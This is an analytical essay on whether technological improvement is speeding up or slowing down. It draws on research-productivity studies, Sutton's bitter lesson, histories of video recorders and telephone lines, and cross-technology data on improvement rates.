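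In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object to dividing a year's growth by the number of researchers working that year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth over many years and also goes out of date, so each year's growth partly reflects earlier work. That seems a fair criticism of any single year's figure. If research effort grows rapidly and only raises growth decades later, this method would also exaggerate the decline in research productivity, though a lag alone could hardly account for an 18-fold fall for chips.

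In *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Using 45 years of data on American firms, they find that patents per unit of research input have risen. A firm that increases its patenting still gains about as much labour productivity as before, but the part of firms' growth that patenting doesn't explain has shrunk. If patents are a good measure of ideas, something other than a shortage of ideas caused the slowdown. But patent counts can mislead, because a patent can cover a trivial improvement as easily as a major one.

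### The reply that new technologies carry progress

A more basic objection is that Bloom and colleagues look for progress within existing technologies, when most of it comes from new kinds of technology. Clancy reports this argument from Guzey and Rischel (2021). Breeders may find it harder and harder to produce a faster horse, but that matters little once someone has invented the car. On this view, each technology improves more slowly as it matures, and inventors keep up the overall pace by moving to the next one.

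Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection. If nobody could improve existing products and all growth came from new ones, they argue, research productivity for the whole economy should hold steady, but they find it fell 41-fold since the 1930s. Their medical data support a similar point on a smaller scale. The data count years of life saved by any treatment, so a switch from an exhausted line of research to a fresh one would show up as a gain. Their data on firms count sales of any product, including new ones, and research productivity fell in most of the firms.

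This answers the objection for broad areas, with some gaps. Total factor productivity can slow for reasons unrelated to invention, such as consumers spending more on services, and a firm's sales can grow because its market did. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that if all the additional researchers went into improving old products, the few who invent new ones could be as productive as ever. They think this is unlikely, because it's hard to see why the number of people working on new products would never rise as the population grows.

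Clancy concludes from the wider literature that, with few exceptions, constant percentage progress takes growing research effort. He is less sure about the cause. Improvements may be inherently harder to find, or the institutions that organise research may have got worse.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI developers often have to throw away knowledge, contrary to the assumption so far that they keep it. Researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into a system. He says this always helps in the short term, but progress later levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way. The breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that improves with more computing power. He has in mind search, where a program explores many possibilities, and learning, where it adjusts itself to data or experience.

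Most of his examples are narrow systems. Many computer-chess researchers spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants who drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Computer vision programs once looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen, but neural networks that learn their own features have replaced those programs.

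Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, adding expertise would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But the cost of computation falls exponentially, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, a method that can use more computation overtakes one that can't. Expert knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it less able to use extra computation. This resembles McNerney and colleagues' result about interactions, although Sutton doesn't put it in those terms.

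If Sutton is right, a narrow field can make real advances over a long period and still owe most of its progress to computing power developed outside the field. Researchers would accumulate a lot of knowledge specific to games or speech, but much of it would become useless the next time methods changed. The pace of progress would then depend on the supply of computing power. Even if the price of computation fell at a steady exponential rate, progress might not accelerate or even stay steady, because that depends on how much each extra unit of computation improves performance. Sutton's essay gives no rates of improvement, so its argument about what drives progress bears only indirectly on the pace.

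Sutton bases his argument on well-known successes picked in hindsight and doesn't count the fields where expertise kept its value. His examples also build on earlier work more than his argument suggests. Search and learning algorithms came out of decades of research, and Sutton notes that modern vision networks still rely on convolution, a design that applies the same small filter across a whole image. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to the engine they had refined for years instead of replacing it. A more defensible version of the lesson is that general methods accumulate better than specialised knowledge does.

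On Bloom and colleagues' figures, the chip industry had to multiply its research effort 18-fold to keep chips improving. Sutton writes that massively more computing power "inevitably becomes available", which was a reasonable description for AI researchers before 2019, because chips got better without any effort on their part. AI developers could discard their own accumulated knowledge partly because chip designers kept building on earlier chip research.

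### Whose effort sets the pace

Basnet and Magee, like Bloom and colleagues, expect steady exponential improvement to be common. Both explanations require research effort to grow somewhere, but the researchers disagree about whether it has to grow in the field itself.

Basnet and Magee think a field's own research effort has little effect on how fast it improves. They rely on a study of 28 technologies in which Benson and Magee found no correlation between a field's rate of improvement and either its number of patents or its rate of patenting. Benson and Magee compare the world's stock of inventions and science to a rising sea that lifts every field, and say that how fast each field rises depends on the nature of its technology. On this view, a small group of engineers can keep improving a technology rapidly by adopting what others invent. Bloom and colleagues, by contrast, think a field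 slows down unless its own research effort keeps growing.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Under Jones's equation, the settled growth rate depends on how fast effort grows, not on how large it is. A field with 100 researchers and one with 10,000 will improve at the same rate if both workforces grow by 4% a year and φ and λ are the same. So a comparison of patent counts, which mostly reflect a field's size, could easily show no correlation even if every field needed growing effort to keep improving at the same rate. Patents are also a doubtful measure of effort if, as Fort and colleagues report, firms now get more of them from the same research input.

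Bloom and colleagues' measure has the opposite weakness. If a technology improves at a steady 35% a year while research effort rises 18-fold, research productivity falls 18-fold by arithmetic, whether the additional researchers were essential or made no difference. The calculation rules out growth rising in proportion to effort, but it can't show what would have happened with fewer researchers. The 1,000-fold figure for chips above, for instance, holds only if effort in the field drives the growth rate.

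Their crop data allow a rough check, because effort grew by different amounts in different crops. Between 1969 and 2009, seed research rose about 23-fold for both corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Combined with the changes in research productivity, these figures imply that the yearly rate of improvement fell by more than half for corn, rose by about a quarter for soybeans, nearly tripled for cotton and fell by about half for wheat. The crops with the largest increases in effort didn't do best, which favours Basnet and Magee. But four crops are a small sample, weather affects yields, and breeders may have put more money into corn because its yields were getting harder to raise.

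The behaviour of chip firms, however, suggests that their growing research effort was necessary. Dozens of competing companies kept raising their research budgets for four decades, which would have been strange if they could have achieved the same improvement by waiting for outside science. Outside knowledge surely helped them, but it seems unlikely to have kept transistor counts doubling every two years if the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size.

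## How the video recorder and the analogue telephone improved

The video recorder and the analogue telephone have complete histories, from the first working models to the digital systems that replaced them, whereas chip makers are still improving their product. In both cases it is fairly clear which advances depended on which. The pace of improvement is harder to establish because consistent measurements are scarce and different measures yield different rates.

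### Magnetic tape and where its parts came from

In 1878 Oberlin Smith made the first device for recording sound magnetically by combining telephone parts (a coil, a microphone and a speaker) with piano wire, according to Funk's *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, a study of audio and video recording. Wire recorders never sold well. In the 1920s inventors replaced the wire with tape coated in magnetic powder, and a German company developed the idea into the Magnetophon in the mid-1930s. After the Second World War, American engineers studied requisitioned Magnetophons and used what they learned to build professional tape recorders, according to *Historical Development of Magnetic Recording and Tape Recorder*.

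Much of what made tape practical came from other industries. Funk traces the coating method to cigarette makers, who wanted to attach gold foil to cigarettes without leaving a residue on smokers' lips. Iron particles and magnetic coils had improved because of demand for telecommunications equipment, plastics because of consumer products, and vacuum-tube amplifiers because of radios and music players. So the tape recorder could improve quickly in the 1930s with fairly little research on the recorder itself, which is consistent with Benson and Magee's rising sea.

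### Why the recording head had to move

A recorder's head is an electromagnet with a narrow gap. The signal varies the magnetism at the gap, which leaves a magnetic pattern on the passing tape, and on playback the pattern produces a current in the head. The length of tape that one cycle of the signal takes up is:

length of one cycle = speed of the tape past the head ÷ frequency

If this length is shorter than the gap, opposite magnetisations inside the gap cancel and the head can't read the signal.

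Sound goes up to about 20,000 cycles a second and a television picture up to about 4.2 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The VCR Story* (1988). At 15 inches a second, a common speed for professional audio recorders, one cycle of the highest sound takes up 19 micrometres of tape, while one cycle of the finest picture detail would take up 0.09 micrometres. Even the much better heads of the mid-1970s had gaps of 0.3 micrometres.

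The obvious solution was to run the tape faster. The electronics company RCA spent several years trying this, and Funk reports that by 1953 its machine still needed a tape speed of 360 inches a second. At that speed, a 17-inch reel lasted four minutes and no mechanism could handle the tape reliably.

But the equation only requires the head and the tape to move quickly relative to each other, so Ampex, a small Californian maker of audio recorders, moved the head. Its engineers mounted four heads on a drum that spun across a two-inch-wide tape, while the tape moved at 15 inches a second, one twenty-fourth of RCA's speed. Each head wrote a short track across the width of the tape, and the tape advanced just far enough to leave room for the next track.

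The VHS home recorder, which worked on a similar principle 20 years later, shows how much tape this saves. Its heads passed over the tape at 5.8 metres a second, but the tape itself, according to HowStuffWorks, moved at only 33 millimetres a second. A two-hour film therefore took 240 metres of tape, whereas a fixed head writing a single track at the same relative speed would have used about 42 kilometres.

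Ampex still needed other advances. The Computer History Museum's *1956* credits the company's success to a better head design and to frequency modulation, which radio engineers already used. When Ampex demonstrated the recorder to broadcasters in Chicago in 1956, the picture quality stunned them, and television stations bought the machine even though it cost about $50,000.

RCA and Ampex both built on the existing audio recorder, but RCA's design stayed closer to it and kept the one feature that could not be scaled up to video. Inherited designs can hold engineers back when the new task is different enough.

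### From the television studio to the home

Each track on Ampex's four-head recorder was too short to hold a complete picture, so the machine spread each frame over 16 tracks, and small differences between the heads showed up as bands across the screen. In a helical recorder, the tape wraps around the drum at an angle, like the stripe on a candy cane, so each head writes a long slanted track. Sawazaki, Yagi and colleagues began work on such a recorder at Toshiba in 1953 and completed an experimental machine with a single head in 1958, according to their paper *A New Video-Tape Recording System*. Each track on that machine held a whole field, one of the two sets of lines that make up a television frame.

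According to *Technological Pioneering and Competitive Advantage* (Rosenbloom and Cusumano, 1987), Alex Maxey at Ampex also developed helical recording, without knowing about the Toshiba work. The two independent inventions suggest that existing parts had made the technique feasible.

Helical recorders were simpler and cheaper, but their pictures were worse at first. Funk argues that this disadvantage gradually disappeared as recording density, the amount of information that fits on a given area of tape, increased. He considers this the most important improvement in the history of the technology. *The Videotape Recorder*, a survey, relates improvements since 1956 "directly and exclusively" to density. That seems too strong, since colour and easy loading also mattered to buyers, but density did affect almost everything else. A denser recording needs less tape, which allows smaller reels and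 a smaller, cheaper machine.

Japanese companies learned by copying. In 1958 Sony built a replica of Ampex's recorder in three months, then used its experience with transistors to build a smaller machine with a helical scanner. Rosenbloom and Cusumano count four generations of helical recorders between 1962 and 1976, each keeping much of the previous design and adding new parts. Almost every manufacturer later licensed a drum design that Ampex invented in 1964. Sony changed how it made heads after exchanging information with Philips, and DuPont, Fuji Film and TDK developed better tape. Video recorders also took the cassette from audio recorders, and methods for designing and assembling circuits from television sets.

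Sony's U-Matic of 1971 used these parts in a cassette recorder, which sold well to schools and companies but was too big and expensive for homes. Sony's Betamax (1975) and JVC's VHS (1976) used about a quarter as much tape per hour. IEEE Spectrum attributes the reduction to several advances that worked together. The recording heads had gaps about a tenth of their earlier size, so they could write narrower tracks, and a cobalt alloy coating made the tape sensitive enough to hold finer patterns. Better circuits reduced the noise in the picture.

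Engineers also found a way to remove the blank strips between tracks, which kept a head from picking up signals from the neighbouring track. In azimuth recording, one head tilts slightly to the left and the other to the right, so each reads its own tracks well and the other's badly. The method worked for black-and-white recorders in the late 1960s but failed for colour, because colour signals used lower frequencies that still leaked between tracks. Nobutoshi Kihara at Sony solved this by reversing the phase of the colour signal on alternate tracks, so that the leaked signals could cancel. JVC found a similar solution with a 90-degree shift. These solutions would not have been much use without azimuth recording, which needed one of them to work for colour.

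Shiraishi and Hirota (1978), of JVC, described VHS as building on 18 years of advances in recording density, colour and cassettes. This history is a very clear case of cumulative advance.

Rosenbloom and Cusumano say that by 1970 the engineers at RCA, Ampex and the leading Japanese companies all had access to the technology a home recorder required. RCA and Ampex still failed, mostly because they could not turn their designs into products a factory could make cheaply. Kihara thought there were at least ten ways to build a home recorder, and his team split into small groups and spent about 18 months trying them all. They then spent another 18 months preparing the chosen design for production. This fits Weitzman's view that people run out of capacity to develop combinations before they run out of combinations.

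### Whether the recorder improved faster over time

The area of tape used per hour is the easiest measure to follow across machines. The Ampex figure below is calculated from the width and speed of its tape. Rosenbloom and Cusumano give the figures for Betamax and the PV-100, Sony's first helical recorder, and IEEE Spectrum gives the U-Matic figure. The last column shows the yearly growth in recording time per square metre of tape since the machine in the row above.

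| Machine | Year | Tape per hour | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampex studio recorder | 1956 | 70 m² | – |
| Sony PV-100 | 1962 | 19.8 m² | 23% |
| U-Matic | 1971 | about 8 m² | 11% |
| Betamax | 1975 | 1.8 m² | 45% |

These figures are only weak evidence that improvement slowed down and then sped up sharply, because the machines differ in more than tape use. The PV-100 recorded in black and white and the U-Matic in colour, so the 11% understates the progress between them. The Ampex machine had to meet broadcast standards, which home recorders did not.

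The U-Matic may also have used more tape than it had to. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, report that Sony seemed ready to introduce a smaller machine with azimuth recording as early as 1970. Its partners weren't ready to mass-produce one, so the companies compromised on a machine with wider tape. If so, part of the jump between 1971 and 1975 made up for the delay. IEEE Spectrum reports instead that Sony tried azimuth recording in the U-Matic and could not make it work in colour, in which case the jump came from solving a technical problem. From 1962 to 1975, the rate of improvement was 20% a year, slightly below the rate for the six years before.

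*The past Quarter-Century and the Next Decade of Videotape Recording* treats quality more carefully by comparing recorders with roughly equal pictures. It finds that tape use per hour fell to a tenth every ten years from 1956 onwards, an improvement of 26% a year. Recorders with better pictures used more tape but improved at the same rate. This steady exponential trend is the best evidence on how fast the recorder improved before the VHS era. However, it covers only commercially successful machines and leaves out the failures that companies also paid for.

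Price is a less useful measure because it hardly fell between 1965 and 1975, while the product became far better. The PV-100 cost $12,000 in 1962 and the Betamax $1,400 in 1975, but Sony and Ampex had already offered home recorders for less than $1,000 in 1965. Those machines recorded in black and white on open reels, and few people bought them.

Once millions of people owned VHS recorders, the format limited further progress. A new machine had to play old cassettes, so tape use in the standard mode stayed at about 1.5 square metres an hour. Slower modes used a third as much tape but gave a poorer picture. By 1988 the best machines showed 400 to 500 lines of horizontal detail, compared with 240 in the original models, an improvement of roughly 4% to 6% a year. Older recorders couldn't play these higher-resolution tapes. Funk found that broadcasters and music companies, who cared more about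 performance than compatibility, used more than 20 formats between the mid-1950s and the early 2000s, while consumers settled on four for video. The home recorder levelled off largely because its owners wanted to keep using their tapes, since recording density continued to improve in camcorders and computer storage.

A longer series points towards acceleration. Woo and Magee (2017), in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, report that the amount of data a dollar's worth of magnetic tape could store grew by 24.56% a year between 1952 and 2004. The rate was 10.53% using only data up to 1984 and 14.41% using data up to 1994, so most of the improvement must have come late. By then the VHS format had been fixed for years. Funk attributes some of the later gains in density to demand from the computer industry, so this series is better evidence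 about data storage than about video recorders. With only 14 data points in the full series, a few unusually cheap or expensive products could also change the rates for shorter periods considerably.

None of these series includes data on research effort. JVC started the VHS project in 1971 with two engineers from a video development group of ten, and Rosenbloom and Cusumano describe the companies' spending as modest. But tape makers, chip makers and television manufacturers did much of the work on which the recorder depended. Sales to schools and companies, which bought machines that households had rejected, also helped pay for research on the next generation. Without figures for all this effort, we cannot tell whether comparable improvements were becoming easier or harder.

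### How tape lost its place

Tape stored a lot of information cheaply, but finding a particular scene meant winding through everything before it. Funk argues that this drawback mattered more once discs and memory chips came close to tape in capacity and cost. DVD players went on sale in 1997 and used lasers that had improved through their use in bar-code readers and compact disc players. Flash memory, which has no moving parts, then replaced tape in camcorders. In the engineer John Lienhard's terms, this was replacing a technology rather than improving it.

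Most of the specialised knowledge behind the video recorder became useless after the recorder was replaced, but not immediately. The first digital camcorders, in 1995, still used tape. Computer companies adopted helical recording for storing data, and according to the Computer History Museum, that business had about 20 manufacturers by the 1990s, before it declined. Advances made for one product can remain useful elsewhere for some time after that product has reached its limit.

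### How the telephone reached across a continent

Telephone engineers started with a much simpler goal, which was to make a voice audible over a longer wire. Alexander Graham Bell's early transmitter used the energy of the voice to generate the current, so the signal was weak from the start. Thomas Edison and others solved this in the late 1870s with the carbon transmitter, in which sound waves press on carbon and change its electrical resistance. This controls a much stronger current from a battery.

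A stronger signal still loses a constant fraction of its power with each mile of wire. If half the power disappears every 100 miles, about a thousandth is left after 1,000 miles and about a billionth after 3,000. Making the signal ten times stronger at the start would then add only about 330 miles to the range. Thick copper wire reduced the loss enough for a line from New York to Chicago, which opened in 1892, but the copper made this an expensive way to go further.

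The loading coil reduced the loss without more copper. For a typical line, it depends on three properties:

loss per mile ≈ (R/2) × √(C/L)

R is the wire's resistance, C is its capacitance (how much charge the two wires of the line store between them) and L is its inductance (how strongly it opposes changes in current). Quadrupling L halves the loss. Oliver Heaviside worked out in the 1880s that more inductance would help, which surprised many practical engineers. Around 1900, George Campbell at AT&T and Michael Pupin at Columbia University showed how to add inductance by inserting coils at regular intervals, close enough together that the line behaved as if the inductance were spread evenly along it. With these loading coils, a line from New York reached Denver in 1911.

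That was about as far as a signal could go without amplification. In 1906, Lee de Forest had invented a vacuum tube for detecting radio signals. It was too weak and unreliable for telephone lines until Harold Arnold and his colleagues at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing company, improved its vacuum and design. The improved tubes were used to build amplifiers, called repeaters, that restored the signal at points along the line. AT&T's line from New York to San Francisco, which opened in 1915, used both repeaters and loading coils.

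Later engineers removed many of the coils. Coils reduce the loss for ordinary speech, which made them essential in 1911, but they also block higher frequencies. The next big improvement depended on those frequencies, so the coils had become an obstacle by the 1920s.

### How one line came to carry many calls

Once repeaters were available, cost was the main limit on distance, and the line was the expensive part. Carrier systems let one line carry several conversations by moving each to a different band of frequencies, much as radio stations broadcast on different frequencies. Filters at the other end separated the conversations. AT&T's first commercial system, which opened between Baltimore and Pittsburgh in 1918, added four conversations to a pair of wires. It needed vacuum tubes to shift the frequencies as well as to amplify the signals.

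Carrier systems needed far more accurate amplifiers. Slight distortion is tolerable when an amplifier carries one conversation, but when it carries several, the distortion mixes them, so callers hear noise from other people's calls. Errors also build up along the line. If each of 500 amplifiers in a row makes the signal 1% too strong, the final signal is about 145 times too strong.

Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, found the solution in 1927. His negative-feedback amplifier returns a fraction of its output to the input with the sign reversed, so errors in the output partly cancel themselves. If the amplifier's own gain (the factor by which it strengthens a signal) is A and the returned fraction is β, then:

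gain with feedback = A / (1 + Aβ)

An amplifier with a gain of 10,000 that feeds a hundredth of its output back to its input has a gain with feedback of 99.0. If the tubes age and the gain without feedback falls by half to 5,000, the gain with feedback only falls to 98.0. Distortion also shrinks by a factor of about 100. Engineers could accept losing 99% of the original gain only because tubes had become good enough to provide gain to spare. Black's colleagues Harry Nyquist and Hendrik Bode then worked out how to keep such amplifiers from oscillating.

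Accurate amplifiers made coaxial cable worth using for telephone calls. This cable has one conductor inside another, which keeps signals in and interference out over a wide range of frequencies. The first commercial system opened in 1941 and could carry 480 calls on a pair of coaxial tubes. The first transatlantic telephone cable followed in 1956, with 36 circuits. Its amplifiers had to work on the seabed for decades without repair, so the designers chose old, proven types of vacuum tube. They insulated the cable with polyethylene, a plastic that British chemists had discovered in the 1930s while studying reactions at high pressure.

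Each of these advances depended on earlier ones, but a surprising amount of what they built on came from outside the telephone business, including Heaviside's theory, the vacuum tube and polyethylene. Inventors in other fields also borrowed from the telephone, as when Smith used telephone parts for his recorder.

### Whether the telephone improved faster over time

The longest commercial line from New York grew from about 300 miles (Boston, 1884) to 900 (Chicago, 1892), 2,000 (Denver, 1911) and 3,400 (San Francisco, 1915). It grew by about 15% a year in the first period, 4% in the second and 14% in the third. The slow second period ended with the vacuum tube, so the pace depended heavily on when one borrowed invention became available. Distance is not a useful measure after 1915 because repeaters could in principle carry a call over any distance on land.

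The number of calls on a coaxial line is a better measure for the later period. The table gives the main generations of the American system.

| System | Year | Calls per pair of tubes | Approximate distance between amplifiers | Yearly growth in calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1941 | 480 | 8 miles | – |
| L3 | 1953 | 1,860 | 4 miles | 12% |
| L4 | 1967 | 3,600 | 2 miles | 5% |
| L5 | 1974 | 10,800 | 1 mile | 17% |

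Capacity per line grew more than 22-fold between 1941 and 1974, or about 10% a year on average. The growth rate showed no clear upward or downward trend, though four systems are too few to rule out either. Loss in a coaxial cable rises with frequency, so carrying more calls required more amplifiers per mile. The number of amplifiers grew about eightfold, so capacity per amplifier rose only about threefold, or roughly 3% a year. This figure understates what engineers achieved, because transistors also made later amplifiers smaller and more reliable, but much of the progress came from installing more equipment.

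Transatlantic cables improved much faster. Capacity rose from 36 circuits in 1956 to 138 in 1963, 845 in 1970 and about 4,000 in 1976. It grew 21% a year in the first of these periods and 30% a year in the next two. This looks like mild acceleration, but underwater cables were catching up with land lines. The best coaxial line on land carried about 50 times as many calls as the transatlantic cable in 1956, and less than three times as many by 1976. Designers of underwater cables could use methods that had already worked on land, once they had made the parts reliable enough. The next transatlantic cable, which was the last analogue one, had about the same capacity as the 1976 cable.

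Long-distance call prices suggest a steadier pace of improvement. A three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 in 1915, $4.00 in 1940 and $2.25 in 1960. After adjusting for inflation, the calling time a dollar could buy grew by about 8% a year from 1915 to 1940 and 7% a year from 1940 to 1960. However, AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and regulators influenced how it divided its costs between local and long-distance customers, so the price of a call is only a rough guide to how good the technology was.

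Research effort rose in the meantime. Bell Laboratories had about 3,600 employees when AT&T and Western Electric set it up in 1925, and around 15,000 in the late 1960s. Many of them worked on switches, military projects or basic science, so we can't calculate the growth in cable capacity per researcher working on it. Still, capacity improved at a fairly steady rate while the research staff grew, which is closer to what Bloom and colleagues found for chips than to the strong version of the acceleration view.

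### The end of the analogue line

Even a perfectly accurate amplifier strengthens the noise on the line along with the signal, so noise builds up with distance. Digital transmission avoids this by turning speech into a stream of pulses. A repeater only has to detect whether a pulse is there and, if so, send out a new, clean one. Digital lines therefore largely don't need the precision that Black's amplifier provided.

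AT&T introduced its first commercial digital system, T1, in 1962. It carried 24 calls on two ordinary pairs of wires. Its designers spaced the repeaters about 6,000 feet apart so that they could replace the loading coils in existing manholes. T1 therefore reused the analogue network's cables and manholes, but it made little use of decades of work on analogue amplifiers.

The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls with speech compression. That is ten times the capacity of the 1976 cable, or growth of 21% a year, slightly slower than the growth in analogue cable capacity over the previous two decades. Woo and Magee report a faster rate of 35.93% a year for data speeds on the internet's main lines between 1965 and 2004, from 11 data points. The rate was about 32% when they ended the series in 1994 and 33% when they ended it in 2002, so it was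 close to steady for most of the period. Their series measures digital data links, so it can't show how fast the analogue telephone improved.

Telephone engineers worked out the digital method, pulse-code modulation, long before they could use it widely. Funk dates it to the 1930s, when telephone companies wanted to fit more messages onto their wires, and says digital audio recording became practical only after decades of progress in components. The digital recording systems that replaced analogue tape later used the same method.

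## Improvement rates across many technologies

The video recorder and coaxial telephone cable improved at rates that did not clearly rise or fall, but two technologies are too few to show whether that is usual. Other researchers have compared improvement rates across dozens of technologies, from mechanical clocks to medical scanners.

### Lienhard's rule

Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, asked how the pace of improvement had changed over several centuries. He reasoned that engineers and their customers come to expect a certain improvement in a device over an engineer's working life, which he put at 30 years, and that they neither demand nor absorb more. The quality of the device should then multiply by the same factor, n, every 30 years:

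quality after t years = starting quality × n^(t/30)

If n is 2, quality doubles every 30 years, a rise of 2.3% a year. Lienhard calculated n for 14 technologies. He compiled five of the data series himself and took four from the *Guinness Book of World Records* and five from earlier papers. The last column of the table converts his values to yearly rates.

| Technology | Measure | Years | n | Improvement per year |
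|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.96 | 2.3% |
| Steam power plants | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 3.1% |
| Human flight | Greatest height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 3.3% |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 2.1% |
| Well drilling | Depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 3.1% |
| Low temperatures | Coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 11% |
| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 4.2% |
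| Incandescent lamps | Light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 6.4% |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 39% |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Greatest height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 25% |
| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 | 47% |
| Computers | Speed of addition | 1945–1970 | 10^12 | 151% |
| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 × 10^9 | 104% |

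Lienhard concluded that a technology keeps improving at the same rate once serious development begins. Land transport, for example, improved by about 2% a year from the steam carriage to the cars of the 1960s, even after aircraft had overtaken it.

But technologies that began later often improved much faster. The four that began before the 1830s have values of n between 1.86 and 2.64, and most of the later ones have far higher values. Lienhard measured how long a technology takes to become 2.7 times better. That time was about 40 years for technologies that began before 1832, and it was roughly 3% shorter for each year after 1832 that a technology began. He calculated that if the trend continued, a device invented in 1979 would become 2.7 times better every eight months, or about five million times better in a decade.

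Lienhard explained the change by saying that in the 1830s "technology began to breed more technology". People who saw technology improving quickly began to expect faster improvement from whatever came next. They did not expect more from devices they already knew, which he attributed to a kind of conservatism that sets in early in every field. He also quoted the historian Donald Cardwell, who described how industrial research laboratories and a growing profession of trained engineers and scientists appeared in the nineteenth century.

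Cardwell's account is about research effort as much as inherited knowledge, and Lienhard accepted that his own result implied more resources for development. Lienhard's data don't include research effort, so they can't show whether effort or inherited knowledge mattered more.

If the pattern is real, advances in one technology mostly speed up the technologies that come after it. The top speed of human travel grew by about 2% a year on land and 8% a year in the air. The rate was constant within each mode, so the acceleration appears only when the two are combined. This could explain why Nagy and colleagues found a century of acceleration in computing and communications even though telephone cable capacity grew steadily, since their series span several technologies that replaced one another.

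### How far the definitions decide the result

Lienhard excludes any improvement in a technology after it is "complete", meaning that further inventions can no longer improve it indefinitely. Steam power plants improved by 3.1% a year until about 1850, but their efficiency rose by only about 1% a year between 1843 and 1902, from 14% to 27%. Lienhard leaves out this slower period because materials and the laws of thermodynamics had become the main limits. This is a reasonable distinction for an engineer, but it removes much of the evidence that improvement gets harder.

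Slowdowns in technological progress are easy to find. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) presents 11 data series containing 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus. The series are examples of stopping, so they can't show how common stopping is.

Treating a technology based on a new principle as a replacement for the old one also removes some of the acceleration. Lienhard ended his clock series when electrical and atomic clocks brought enormous gains in accuracy, but he didn't apply this rule consistently. His land transport series combines steam carriages, locomotives, petrol cars and a jet-powered car, which a stricter reading of his own definition would split into several technologies with different rates of improvement.

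A constant rate over a long period can also hide large changes within it. By Lienhard's figures, the best clock of 1758 took almost ten days to drift by a second, while the Greenwich Observatory clock of 1850 took less than seven. Accuracy then improved tenfold by 1904. His series for land transport has one car from 1935, at 301 miles an hour, and one from 1965, at 614, which suggests steady growth of 2.4% a year. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) uses the sequence of land speed records instead. The record rose by 1.8 miles an hour per year shortly before jet-propelled cars arrived and by 164 afterwards. Relative to the record speeds at the time, growth went from less than 1% a year to more than 25%.

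Younger technologies show faster rates partly because their series are shorter. Lienhard followed clocks for 520 years, including decades without progress, but integrated circuits for only their first 17. Early progress can be extremely fast. Balloonists in Paris reached 84 feet on 15 October 1783 and 9,000 feet on 1 December. The rate over those seven weeks would be the fastest in the table, but balloonists then went little higher for well over a century.

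Integrated circuits didn't keep improving at their early rate either. The number of components doubled every year in Lienhard's data, but it has doubled about every two years since 1971, according to Bloom and colleagues' figures.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the scale. Lienhard measured coldness by the inverse of absolute temperature, which grows without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. The record low fell from 4.2 degrees above absolute zero in 1908 to 0.287 degrees in 1933. That is a 15-fold increase in coldness on his scale, but an improvement of only about 1% when measured in degrees below room temperature. His scale is the better one for physics, but it shows rapid exponential growth where the other could suggest that progress was ending.

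### Steady rates in later data

Christopher Magee and his co-authors at MIT measured progress in more technologies and with stricter rules. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (2014), Magee, Basnet and colleagues reported that performance rose exponentially with time in all 28 technologies they examined, even where the number of patents did not. If patents are a fair measure of effort, some technologies can improve steadily without an exponential rise in their own research effort.

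Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, list the rates. The median is about 15%.

| Technology | Rate k |
|---|---|
| Electric motors | 3.1% |
| Milling machines | 3.4% |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% |
| Solar cells | 9.5% |
| Aircraft | 12.2% |
| Genome sequencing | 29.3% |
| Magnetic information storage | 31.9% |
| Integrated circuit processors | 36.3% |
| Magnetic resonance imaging | 47.5% |
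| Optical information transmission | 65.1% |

These rates are the k in the formula performance = starting performance × e^(kt). For technologies that improve slowly, k is almost the same as yearly percentage growth, but at higher rates yearly growth is noticeably larger than k. A k of 65.1% means performance grows by 92% a year.

The newer data support Lienhard's finding that rates differ enormously, but not his forecast for new technologies. Even at 65.1%, optical transmission improves about 670-fold in a decade, far less than five million-fold. For a technology that began in the mid-1950s, his trend implies that performance should more than double every year. Solar cells date from then and improve by about 10% a year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the cost of nuclear electricity, which also became commercial in the 1950s, has generally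 gone up. The kind of technology seems to matter much more than its starting date.

However, a good exponential fit is not strong evidence of a constant rate. If a technology's yearly growth rose steadily from 20% to 40% over 20 years, a straight line through the logarithm of its performance would still explain about 99% of the variation. Researchers who check only whether an exponential curve fits well could easily miss this acceleration.

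Farmer and Lafond used a more demanding test. They took the costs of 53 technologies, pretended not to know what happened after a certain date, and forecast the later costs from the earlier ones. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average change + random shock

In the model, each technology's average yearly change in cost is fixed, but a shock permanently moves the starting point for later changes. A lucky breakthrough therefore makes the technology cheaper from then on without changing its expected rate of improvement. The forecast errors were roughly as large as the model predicts. Some trends broke, but Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

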